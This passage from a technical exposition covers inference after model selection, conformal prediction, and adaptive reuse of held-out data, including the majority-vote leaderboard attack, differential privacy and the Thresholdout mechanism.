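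The difficult case is a tide effect of about one standard error. The data cannot reliably distinguish it from no effect, yet leaving it out shifts the temperature estimate by an amount comparable to that estimate's standard error. More data would make this effect detectable, but a smaller one would then cause the same problem.

In the theorem, the team estimates the probability that the error falls below a given value. Suppose a method for doing this becomes accurate for each fixed set of coefficients as the number of days, $n$, grows. Then for some coefficients within a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ of those with no tide effect, its estimate is off by more than a fixed amount with a probability that, in large samples, is at least the chance of keeping an irrelevant tide variable. That chance is 5% for a test at the 5% level. Among only the samples in which the team keeps the tide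 variable, the corresponding lower bounds on the probability of such a miss are as large as 1/2 or 1.

The result also holds for other common selection rules and for resampling methods such as the bootstrap. It does not hold when temperature and tide are uncorrelated in large samples, because dropping one then does not affect the estimate for the other. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) gives similar results without conditioning on the selected model.

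The theorem therefore rules out uniformly reliable estimates of this distribution, and so any interval whose validity depends on such an estimate. It does not rule out valid intervals after selection, as Lee and colleagues point out. Simultaneous intervals use a worst-case constant instead of an estimated distribution. Conditional intervals hold enough of the data fixed that the remaining distribution depends on only one unknown coefficient. Both are also for a different quantity, the coefficient in the selected model, so leaving out the tide changes what is being estimated and does not bias the estimate. If the team wants the effect of temperature with all 20 variables included, it can fit the full model without selection and use the textbook interval.

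### Prediction after selection

A classifier's true error means the same thing whichever variables it uses and whatever else the team tried. We can therefore compare error certificates for two models directly, even though their coefficients for temperature may measure different things. Choosing the model with the best result still introduces bias.

*Conformal prediction* deals with that bias for prediction intervals. Suppose a model estimates the length of a fish from its photo, and a team has measured 99 fish that were not used in training. The team sorts the model's errors on these fish by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 cm. The interval for a new fish is the model's estimate plus or minus 4 cm. If the 99 fish and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new fish's error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. This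 holds for any model and any distribution. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 fish, so coverage may be lower for some sets.

The guarantee fails if the team tries many models on the 99 fish and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. That choice depends on the 99 fish but not on the new one, so the 100 fish are no longer exchangeable.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, restore the symmetry by including the new fish in the selection. For each possible length, they assume the new fish has that length, choose the best model using all 100 fish, and keep the length if the chosen model's error on the new fish is small enough. At the true length, the selection treats all 100 fish alike, so the set of kept lengths contains the true length with probability at least 90%. This guarantee does not weaken as the number of models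 grows, but the set may become wider because it can combine intervals from several models that could have been chosen.

A test on protein data used 400 models, 500 calibration points and a target of 90%. The best single model's intervals had an average width of 14.01.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowest model, no correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Narrowest model, worst-case correction for 400 models | 99.2% | 19.76 |
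| Separate data for selection and calibration | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Selection that includes the new point | 89.9% | 14.18 |

Ignoring the selection did little harm here, although the general bound for that method guarantees only about 80.5% coverage. In Liang and colleagues' simulations with 100 calibration points, the loss of coverage grew substantially as more models were added.

The team may also want to choose a different model for each fish. In *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) do this by choosing at random in a way that favours small sets. If the probability of selecting each set is at most $e^\eta$ times a value fixed in advance, and each set misses the truth with probability at most $\alpha$, the chosen set misses with probability at most $\alpha e^\eta$. With ten sets and $e^\eta=2$, the rule can choose evenly among the five smallest, and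 sets with 95% coverage give 90% after selection. Always taking the smallest of the ten requires $e^\eta=10$, so the sets need 99% coverage to give the same 90%. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) also lets the model vary with the input and keeps exact average coverage.

### Searches without a list or a rule

Simultaneous intervals account only for the team's choice among models built from variables it listed beforehand. If the team notices that the counts fell on three days after storms and adds a storm variable that was not on the list, the intervals do not account for that addition. Conformal methods have a similar limit, because they start from models that someone trained on other data.

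Conditional inference requires knowing what the team would have done with every other dataset. Neufeld and colleagues note that it is therefore unsuitable when nobody formalized or recorded the exploration.

Data splitting lets the team search the first half for a model in any way. As with any holdout, the textbook interval computed on the second half is valid only if the team does not revise its model after seeing results from that half.

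## How repeated use of the same held-out data misleads

Most teams use a holdout more than once. After the seabass team has scored its classifier on the same held-out photos a few hundred times and adjusted it in response to the scores, the classifier depends partly on those photos, and its score on them may no longer be close to its true accuracy.

### The game of adaptive data analysis

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model this situation as a game between an analyst and a *mechanism*, the procedure that holds the data and answers questions about them. The analyst asks *statistical queries*. A statistical query is a function $q$ that gives every possible data point a value between 0 and 1, and its correct answer is the average of $q$ over the whole distribution. If $q$ is 1 for the photos that a classifier mislabels and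 0 for the rest, for example, the correct answer is the classifier's true error. The game goes as follows:

1. The mechanism receives $n$ independent points from an unknown distribution. The analyst does not see them.
2. The analyst chooses a query, and the mechanism returns an answer.
3. They repeat this until the analyst has asked $k$ queries. Each query may depend on the *transcript*, the record of all earlier queries and answers.
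4. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all $k$ answers are within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the correct ones.

Restricting the analyst to statistical queries rules out little, because means, correlations and error rates are all statistical queries. Hardt and Ullman (2014) state in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that almost all natural learning algorithms can run on such queries alone.

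In this game the analyst may ask any query, because the game is about analysts for whom nobody has fixed a class of queries with finite VC dimension. If all the queries had to come from one such class, uniform convergence would cover every query in it at once, and it would not matter whether the analyst chose them adaptively.

The simplest mechanism returns each query's average on the sample, as an ordinary holdout does. If the analyst fixes all $k$ queries in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the largest error to the order of $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. If the queries are adaptive, the worst-case error is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the sample size needed for a tolerance $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\log k$. In the worst case, reusing a holdout that reports raw averages therefore takes about as much data as splitting the data into $k$ parts and using a new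 part for each query.

### A majority vote of random classifiers

A simple attack reaches this worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) credits it to Blum and Hardt, who studied competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). Suppose the holdout has 10,000 photos.

1. The analyst writes 400 classifiers that label every possible photo by a coin flip, and submits them all.
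2. By chance, their scores differ from 50% by about 0.4 points on average. The analyst reverses every classifier that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
3. The analyst combines the 400 classifiers by majority vote and submits the result.

After step 2, each classifier labels any given holdout photo correctly with probability about 0.504. The correct label gets 201.6 of the 400 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right on about 56% of the holdout photos. On a new photo, the 400 votes are still coin flips, so the combination's true accuracy is 50%.

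For $k$ classifiers and $n$ photos, the gap is about $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The table compares this gap with the 95% margin for the same number of classifiers fixed in advance, including the final one.

| Random classifiers | Holdout score of the vote | True accuracy | Margin if all were fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 53.2% | 50% | 2.0 points |
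| 400 | 56.3% | 50% | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 62.5% | 50% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 50% | 2.5 points |

*Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith and Ullman, 2025) gives a stronger version that weights each classifier's vote by how far its score was from 50%. With 400 classifiers, it raises the holdout score to about 58%.

The union bound over 401 classifiers allows a gap of only 2.2 points, but it requires a list of classifiers that does not depend on the holdout photos. The 400 random classifiers meet this condition, and their scores are close to their true accuracy. The combination depends on the photos because the analyst used the classifiers' scores on them to decide which ones to reverse.

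A list of every combination the analyst might have submitted has $2^{400}$ entries, one for each pattern of reversals. The union bound over that list gives a margin of 11.9 points, which exceeds the actual gap of 6.3. In general, $k$ yes-or-no answers can lead to $2^k$ different final classifiers, and the logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$. This is why the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ even though only the last query depends on earlier answers.

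Rounding the scores would not stop the attack, since it uses only whether each score is above or below 50%. The attack is harder when there are more than two possible labels. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with $m$ equally likely labels and an analyst who knows nothing about them beforehand, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{k/(nm)}$, up to logarithmic factors and for moderate $k$. They also attacked an ImageNet test set with 50,000 images and 1,000 labels. The attack started from the predictions of a model with about 75% accuracy and, in its most effective form, chose only among the labels that the model ranked highest for each image. With 5,000 queries, it inflated the score by about 3 points. Smith and Ullman's weighted vote would gain about 12 points on a two-label problem of the same size.

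### Freedman's paradox and ordinary tuning

Reuse can mislead even analysts acting in good faith. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated 100 rows of data in which the 50 explanatory variables and the outcome were independent random noise. An analyst who fits a regression to such data, keeps the promising variables and fits a second regression to the same rows will often find a highly significant relationship, a result known as *Freedman's paradox*.

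In *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) reran the simulation 1,000 times, each time keeping the variables whose p-values in the first regression were below 0.25. The table gives the averages. The F-test is the standard test of whether the variables in a regression jointly explain anything.

| | All 50 variables | Selected variables, same data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation explained | 50% | 31% |
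| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression explains half the variation because 50 variables can fit 100 rows of noise fairly closely. The F-test allows for this and correctly finds no significant relationship. The analyst then keeps about 12 or 13 variables. If the analyst had picked that many noise variables in advance, they would have explained about 12% or 13% of the variation, so the second regression's 31% looks impressive. The second F-test allows for the variables in that regression but not for the 37 or so that the analyst discarded.

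Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured the effect on confidence intervals. They used 40 rows, 20 noise variables and stepwise selection, a common procedure that adds and removes variables according to their p-values. The 95% intervals for the selected variables contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time. In a second simulation, one variable had a weak effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept it, its estimated effect averaged 0.168, because the procedure tends to keep a weak variable only in samples that exaggerate its effect.

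Post-selection inference can correct intervals like these, but months of tuning a classifier involve many rounds of selection, often without a list of the candidates or a fixed rule for choosing among them.

Dwork and colleagues give an example that is closer to tuning. An analyst has $n$ data points with $d$ measurements each and wants a weighted sum of the measurements with a high average. The analyst checks whether each measurement's sample average is positive or negative and gives that measurement a weight of the same sign, with all weights equal in size. If every measurement is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true average of the weighted sum is zero. But if the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the average on the sample is about $\sqrt{2d/(\pi n)}$. For 1,000 measurements and 10,000 data points, this is 0.25, or 25 standard errors above zero.

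The same thing happens when a team keeps whichever changes raise its holdout score. Suppose the seabass classifier is right on 8,000 of the 10,000 holdout photos and guesses on the other 2,000, which are murky. Its holdout score and true accuracy are both about 90%. The team tries 100 changes, each of which reverses the classifier's predictions on a different 20 murky photos and leaves its true accuracy the same. The team keeps a change if the score goes up and undoes it otherwise. Each attempt adds about 1.8 correct photos on average, so after 100 attempts the score is about 91.8%, while the true accuracy is still 90%. This gap of about 1.8 points is larger than the 1.4-point margin for a single classifier fixed in advance.

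Google Research warns of the same problem with internal benchmarks, which companies use repeatedly to choose models, tune settings and test a system before release.

### How many queries any mechanism can answer

Mechanisms that add random noise can answer about $n^2$ adaptive queries with a fixed tolerance, whereas raw averages can fail after about $n$. Hardt and Ullman proved that no computationally efficient mechanism can answer more than about $n^3$ queries in general. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about $n^2$, which nearly matches what the noisy mechanisms achieve.

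Both proofs use *fingerprinting codes*, which Boneh and Shaw introduced to catch people who share films or software illegally. The seller puts a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy. Several customers may mix their copies to disguise the source, but any mark that all their copies share also appears in the mixture. With well-chosen patterns, the seller can trace a mixture back to the customers who made it.

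In the proofs, the data points in the mechanism's sample correspond to the dishonest customers, and its answers to the illegal copy. Steinke and Ullman's attack is easiest to follow for a *natural* mechanism, one that uses only the values of a query on its own sample:

1. The analyst creates a population of points, a constant multiple of $n$ in number. The mechanism receives a random sample of $n$ of them, and the analyst does not know which.
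2. For each query, the analyst picks a probability $p$ at random and gives each point the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is close to $p$. Since the mechanism can estimate $p$ only from the values on its sample, an accurate answer has to be correlated with them.
3. The analyst keeps a score for every point in the population. A point's score goes up when its value agrees with the mechanism's answer and down when it disagrees, with agreement on the rarer value counting for more.
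4. When a score passes a threshold, the analyst concludes that the point is in the sample and leaves it out of later queries.
5. Eventually the analyst has identified the whole sample. The mechanism then has no usable information about new queries and can only guess.

The limit of $n^2$ comes from how the scores grow. The answers do not depend on the value of a point outside the sample, so its score drifts at random and is typically around $\sqrt{\ell}$ in size after $\ell$ queries. The scores of the $n$ sample points together rise by at least a constant per query on average, or about $\ell/n$ per point after $\ell$ queries. This exceeds $\sqrt{\ell}$ once $\ell$ is well above $n^2$. Hardt and Ullman used a code that finds one point in about $n^2$ queries and repeated it for nearly every point, for a total of about $n^3$. Steinke and Ullman kept the scores running throughout, so about $n^2$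 queries were enough to find all the points.

A mechanism that is not natural could read the full definition of a query and compute $p$ directly. The proofs prevent this with encryption. Each data point contains a secret key, and the query gives each point's value in a form that only that point's key can decrypt, so the mechanism can decrypt only the values for its own sample. This assumes that the mechanism runs in a reasonable amount of time and that secure encryption is possible, which requires *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

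The proof also needs the number of possible data points to grow faster than any power of $n$. This number is $2^d$ if each point consists of $d$ bits. If $n$ were much larger than $2^d$, the sample would approximate the whole distribution accurately, and every query could be answered accurately from it.

For larger but still moderate $d$, a mechanism with unlimited computing time can answer a number of queries exponential in $n$. But if $d$ is at least of order $n^2$, each point has room for a separate random key for every query. Encryption with these keys is unbreakable even with unlimited computing power, so the limit of about $n^2$ queries still holds. Hardt and Ullman point out that $d$ is often this large relative to $n$ in genetic studies, which may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. For 500 patients, $n^2$ is 250,000.

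These limits assume a fixed tolerance and are stricter when the answers must be more accurate. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum sample size of about $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ for answering $k$ queries to within a tolerance $\alpha$ when the number of possible data points is unrestricted, and presents a mechanism that nearly achieves it. With 10,000 photos and a tolerance of 2 points, the limit is about 40,000 queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the queries are answered with raw averages, the majority-vote attack exceeds the same tolerance with about 40 random classifiers.

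Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, prove that mechanisms without randomness do much worse. An analyst with unlimited computing power can force any such mechanism into an error above 0.1 within about $n\log n$ queries by listing all the samples consistent with the transcript and simulating the mechanism's answer for each.

In the simplest case, the analyst numbers the points in the population and considers queries of the form "is the point's number at most $j$?". An accurate answer is near 0 for the smallest $j$ and near 1 for the largest. Raising the threshold from $j-1$ to $j$ can change a natural mechanism's answer only if its sample contains point $j$, and few of the samples the analyst still considers possible contain it. So for some $j$, about half of these samples would give an answer above 0.5, and the actual answer rules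 out about half of them. After about $n\log n$ such queries, the analyst knows the sample. An analyst with limited computing power cannot do this in general, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a mechanism without randomness can answer about $n^2$ queries from such an analyst.

The main objection to all these results is that real analysts know something about the problem and ask questions to improve a model rather than to expose the sample. Feldman and colleagues observe that the holdout method would be much less useful if the worst-case bound described what happens in practice. How close ordinary work comes to the worst case is an empirical question.

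## Differential privacy and the reusable holdout

The majority-vote attack works because every holdout photo slightly affects the scores. With 10,000 photos, one photo changes a score by 0.01 points, but an analyst who combines 400 exact scores gains 6.3 points on these photos. Random noise makes the attack less effective. If the mechanism adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score, the analyst often reverses the wrong classifiers, and the gain falls to about 2.8 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain is 0.6 points, but each score is typically off by several points.

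Differential privacy lets us calculate how much noise is enough. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database, but it also turned out to limit overfitting.

### A limit on the influence of one data point

In this section, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure privacy, $\alpha$ is the tolerance for the answers and $\beta$ is a failure probability. Let $M(S)$ be the transcript that results when an analyst questions a mechanism holding the sample $S$. The mechanism is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every analyst, every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one data point, and every set $E$ of possible transcripts,

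$$P\big(M(S)\in E\big)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(S')\in E\big)+\delta.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, $e^\varepsilon$ is about $1+\varepsilon$, so replacing one photo multiplies the probability of any outcome by a factor close to 1. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny, such as one in a million.

Raw averages are not private in this sense. If replacing a photo changes a score from 12.00% to 12.01%, the answer "12.00%" goes from certain to impossible. The standard remedy is to add noise from the Laplace distribution with scale $b$, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$. Replacing one of $n$ photos moves an average by at most $1/n$, which changes the density of any noisy answer by a factor of at most $e^{1/(nb)}$. With 100,000 photos and a noise scale of 1 point ($b=0.01$), each answer is private with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0$.

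An adaptive analysis relies on two further properties of the definition:

- **Post-processing.** Any computation on a private output is just as private, as long as it does not use the data again.
- **Composition.** A series of private answers is private too, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. In the simplest version of this rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, and so do the values of $\delta$.

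The analyst computes each new query from earlier answers, so choosing it is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Answering the query uses the data again, and composition limits how much all the answers together reveal. Many other measures of stability guarantee generalization for a single run of a learning algorithm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that the earlier ones do not compose, so a procedure made of several stable steps can be unstable.

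A sharper composition rule makes noise worthwhile. For $k$ answers that each have privacy $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0$, the total privacy parameter is at most

$$\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon+k\varepsilon(e^\varepsilon-1),$$

if we accept a total $\delta$ of $\delta'$. In the example with 100,000 photos, simple addition gives 0.4 for 400 answers. The sharper rule gives about 0.11 with $\delta'=10^{-6}$. The total grows like $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$ because the small amounts that different answers reveal partly cancel.

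### Why private answers generalize

The *transfer theorem* connects privacy to overfitting. If a mechanism is differentially private and its answers are close to the sample averages, they are also close to the population averages. The first version appeared in the paper that introduced the game between analyst and mechanism. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a much simpler proof with better constants.

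Both conditions are necessary. A mechanism that answers "50%" to every query is perfectly private, but its answers contain no information about the data. Raw averages match the sample exactly but are vulnerable to the majority-vote attack.

The proof starts with a thought experiment in which, after the analyst has finished, we discard the sample $S$ and draw a replacement $S'$ from the distribution of samples given the transcript. This distribution describes what someone who knew the population but had read only the transcript would believe about the sample. The pair of $S'$ and the transcript has the same joint distribution as the pair of $S$ and the transcript, so any statement about the sample and the transcript is as likely to hold for $S'$ as for $S$.

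1. *The answers are close to the averages we expect on the replacement sample.* Suppose all answers are within $\alpha$ of the sample averages, except with probability $\beta$. The same must be true for $S'$, although the mechanism gave its answers before we drew $S'$. If an answer were more than $\alpha+c$ from the expected average on $S'$, it would miss the actual average on $S'$ by more than $\alpha$ with probability greater than $c$. At most a fraction of about $\beta/c$ of transcripts can have this flaw, or the overall failure probability would exceed $\beta$. This part does not use privacy.
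2. *The averages we expect on the replacement sample are close to the population averages.* Take the case $\delta=0$. By Bayes' rule, learning the transcript multiplies the probability that a particular photo is in a given position of the sample by the ratio of two probabilities of that transcript, with and without the photo there. Privacy keeps this ratio between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^\varepsilon$. Since queries take values between 0 and 1, no expected average can move by more than $e^\varepsilon-1$.

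Adding the two parts, and allowing for a positive $\delta$, gives the theorem. If $a_j$ is the answer to query $q_j$ and $q_j(D)$ is its population average, then for any positive $c$ and $d$,

$$P\Big(\max_j|a_j-q_j(D)|>\alpha+(e^\varepsilon-1)+c+2d\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{c}+\frac{\delta}{d}.$$

In the example with 400 answers, the privacy term $e^\varepsilon-1$ is about 11 points. With simple addition it would have been 49 points.

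For the majority-vote attack on raw averages, the first part holds but the second fails. Given the 400 scores, we would expect the vote to be right on about 56% of the photos in a replacement sample, which matches its holdout score. Its population average is only 50%. The gap arises because, without noise, the scores reveal too much about which photos are in the sample.

When the query is a model's error, the answer certifies that error regardless of how the learner arrived at the model. The theorem involves no hypothesis class or VC dimension. It does not guarantee learning, because the learner may never submit a good model.

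### Thresholdout, line by line

A team tuning a classifier already knows its training score and mainly wants to find out whether that score is misleading. Dwork and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Thresholdout. The team may do anything with the training set, but only the algorithm has access to the holdout. The algorithm also needs a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and works as follows:

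1. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$. The result is the noisy threshold.
2. When a query arrives, stop if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout. Draw fresh Laplace noise of scale $4\sigma$, and check whether the two averages differ by more than the noisy threshold plus this noise.
4. If they don't, return the training average and leave the budget unchanged.
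5. If they do, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.

Suppose $T$ is 4 percentage points. If a model mislabels 6% of the training photos and 7% of the holdout photos, the team almost certainly gets back the training error of 6%, which it already knew. If the figures are 6% and 15%, it gets roughly 15% and uses one unit of budget.

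Step 4 can happen any number of times without a further loss of privacy. Replacing one of the $n$ holdout photos changes every difference between a training average and a holdout average by at most $1/n$. If the noisy threshold were also $1/n$ higher, every comparison that previously came out below it would still do so. A single shift in the threshold noise therefore compensates for all of these comparisons, and it changes the probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/(2\sigma n)}$. The one comparison that comes out above the threshold contributes another such factor, and the noisy answer in step 5 contributes $e^{1/(\sigma n)}$. The whole run is therefore private with $\varepsilon=2B/(\sigma n)$ and $\delta=0$, regardless of the number of queries.

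From this, Dwork and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all answers to $k$ adaptive queries are within $\alpha$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\beta$, until $B$ queries have had training averages that are off by more than $\alpha/2$. The holdout needs a size of order

$$\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\alpha^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\;\sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\alpha}}\right\}.$$

The first factor is the sample size needed for $k$ queries fixed in advance. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in $n$, as long as the number of queries that overfit stays below about $n^2$. This is compatible with the limit of about $n^2$ queries for efficient mechanisms, because an analyst attacking the holdout repeatedly triggers step 5.

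The constants in the proof are a serious obstacle, because 10,000 queries with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10 would require about 84 million holdout photos. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use, and they chose smaller ones for their experiment.

That experiment imitates a common way of building a classifier. The 10,000 attributes are independent random noise and the labels are coin flips, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst has 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, computes each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets, and keeps the attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard error in absolute value. An attribute passes this test about 5% of the time, so about 500 are kept. The classifier adds up the selected attributes, with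 a minus sign for those whose correlation is negative, and predicts the sign of the sum.

With 500 selected attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier's accuracy over 100 runs averaged more than 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The two scores agreed because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. The selected attributes' correlations on the holdout average about 1.5 standard errors in the chosen direction, which is enough to produce the 63% accuracy. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and bootstrapping would not have helped, since the analyst would still have validated the correlations and the final classifier on the same data.

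They then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01. Correlations on the training and holdout sets typically differ by about 0.014, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm mostly returned training values and the selection depended very little on the holdout. The classifier overfitted the training set but not the holdout, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the 4-point threshold.

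In a second version, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, enough for the best possible classifier to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. The experiment shows that the method can prevent overfitting without hiding a real pattern, although it used synthetic data and less noise than the theorem requires.

### How much data adaptive queries need

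Thresholdout saves data when most training scores are accurate. An analyst who needs a numerical answer to each of $k$ queries has three main options: splitting the data, adding noise to each average, or using a mechanism that Gribelyuk and colleagues published in November 2026. The table compares them for 10,000 queries and a tolerance of 5 points. The last column includes the constants and logarithmic factors from the proofs, at 95% confidence.

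| Method | Sample size grows like | Without constants or logarithms | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the data into $k$ parts | $k/\alpha^2$ | 4,000,000 | about 26 million |
| Noisy averages (2015–16) | $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ | 40,000 | about 3.7 million |
| Hierarchy of reweighted blocks (2026) | $\sqrt k/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$ | 2,400 | over 100 trillion per block |

The rate for noisy averages follows from the transfer theorem. The total privacy parameter must be about $\alpha$, since it enters the error through $e^\varepsilon-1$. By the sharper composition rule, this requires noise of about $\sqrt k/(n\alpha)$ in each answer. The noise also must not exceed $\alpha$, so $n$ must be about $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$.

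The 3.7 million figure comes from Jung and colleagues' bound for normally distributed noise. At a tolerance of 5 points, that bound requires fewer photos than splitting only above roughly 300 queries, the point at which both methods require about 600,000. Earlier analyses showed an improvement over splitting only for far larger datasets, which Jung and colleagues give as a major reason the theory had had little effect on practice.

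The 2026 rate nearly matches the lower bound for unrestricted data, and the results have been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The gap in the last row comes from a logarithm raised to the fifth power, which alone is a factor of about 800,000 here, and from large constants in the choice of block sizes, so it does not cast doubt on the theorem. A more careful analysis might reduce them considerably, as happened for noisy averages. For now, the result settles how the required sample size grows but does not give the seabass team a usable number.

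### Correcting the sample's bias

Noisy averages need a lot of data because they rely on strong privacy to prevent the sample from becoming biased. Gribelyuk and colleagues allow much weaker privacy and correct the resulting bias by weighting the data points unequally.

Suppose that, given the transcript, a photo in the sample is 20% more likely to be murky than a photo from the river. Dividing the weight of each murky photo by 1.2 corrects the weighted averages. In general, we would weight each photo by the ratio of its population probability to its probability given the transcript. Privacy keeps nearly all of these ratios between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^\varepsilon$. So with high probability there is one set of nearly equal weights, called *reference weights*, that gives accurate answers to all the queries the analyst asked. We can't compute these weights because they depend on the unknown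 distribution, but their existence limits how often the mechanism can be wrong.

To see how, take one block of photos with equal weights, and suppose the mechanism receives a signal whenever a weighted average is too high or too low by a margin $\tau$. If the average is too low, the mechanism raises the weights of photos with high query values. A measure of the distance from the reference weights starts at no more than $\varepsilon^2$, is never negative, and falls by at least $3\tau^2/32$ with each correction, so there can be at most about $11\varepsilon^2/\tau^2$ corrections, however many queries the analyst asks.

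The corrections have to come from other data. A single separate holdout could supply them, but it would have to stay accurate through about $1/\alpha^2$ corrections. By the calculation for noisy averages, it would need about $1/\alpha^3$ photos, or 8,000 at a tolerance of 5 points, compared with 400 for $1/\alpha^2$. The solution is to let the correcting block learn as well, and to correct it with another block that needs to step in less often. The mechanism works as follows:

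1. Divide the sample into $p$ blocks, where $p$ grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$, and start with equal weights in each. At a tolerance of 5 points, there are 12 blocks. The top block, called the *anchor*, keeps its equal weights throughout.
2. For each query, compute the weighted average in every block. Compare each block with the one above it, from the bottom up, using the same kind of noisy threshold test as Thresholdout.
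3. If two neighbours differ by more than about $\alpha/(4p)$, change the weights in both so that their averages move towards each other, with a smaller adjustment in the upper block. Then start again from the bottom.
4. When all neighbours agree, return the bottom block's average plus a little noise.

At each successive level, the privacy parameter halves and the maximum number of corrections falls by a factor of four. These two changes balance, so every block needs about $1/\alpha^2$ photos, up to logarithmic factors. The anchor takes part in so few corrections that it can be very private, and its plain averages stay accurate. Each block is close to its neighbour and the anchor is close to the truth, so the bottom block's error is at most the sum of these small differences, which is less than $\alpha$.

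Only the bottom block releases numerical answers. Its privacy parameter is $1/\sqrt p$ instead of about $\alpha$, so $k$ answers with noise of size $\alpha$ require about $\sqrt k/\alpha$ photos, again up to logarithms. For up to about $1/\alpha^2$ queries (400 in the example), this is no more than the $1/\alpha^2$ photos that a single query needs.

In a variant that serves the same purpose as Thresholdout, the analyst submits a query with an interval, and the mechanism reports whether the true average lies inside it, up to the tolerance $\alpha$. If $R$ is the number of numerical answers and $F$ the number of times the average falls outside the interval, the required sample size is about $\sqrt{R+F}/\alpha+1/\alpha^2$. Accepted intervals add only logarithmic factors. With 100 failures, each followed by a numerical answer, the formula gives about 700 photos at a tolerance of 5 points, while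 $\sqrt B/\alpha^2$ for Thresholdout with a budget of 100 gives 4,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

### Randomness and knowledge of the distribution

All of these mechanisms add random noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that a mechanism without randomness fails after about $n\log n$ queries from an analyst with unlimited computing power. They also showed that a mechanism with $b$ random bits can fail after about $n\log n+b$ queries, so answering $n^2$ queries requires on the order of $n^2$ random bits. For 10,000 photos, that is around 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes.

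In their attack, the analyst must know the mechanism and tailor the queries to it. No single attack could defeat every deterministic mechanism this quickly, because it would also defeat a random choice among them, and randomized mechanisms can answer about $n^2$ queries. The first version of the paper, in July 2026, covered only special cases. Cohen and colleagues obtained the general proof using ChatGPT.

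The result matters more for theory than for practice. If the analyst has limited computing power, the mechanism can extract a few random bits from its own sample and expand them with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness.

Knowing something about the distribution can help more. If the possible data points form a known finite set, older methods need a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of $k$, but their computing time grows with the size of the set, which is exponential in the number of bits per data point. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) achieves the logarithmic rate in reasonable time for data that are *dense* relative to a known prior distribution, meaning that no data point is more than $1/\lambda$ times as likely in the population as under the prior.

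For example, if the team had a simulator that produced photos exactly as they occur in the river, it could use those photos with coin-flip labels as its prior. Each correctly labelled photo is then twice as likely in the population as under the prior, so $\lambda=1/2$, whatever the labelling rule. By contrast, the populations in the lower-bound proofs consist of relatively few points that carry secret keys.

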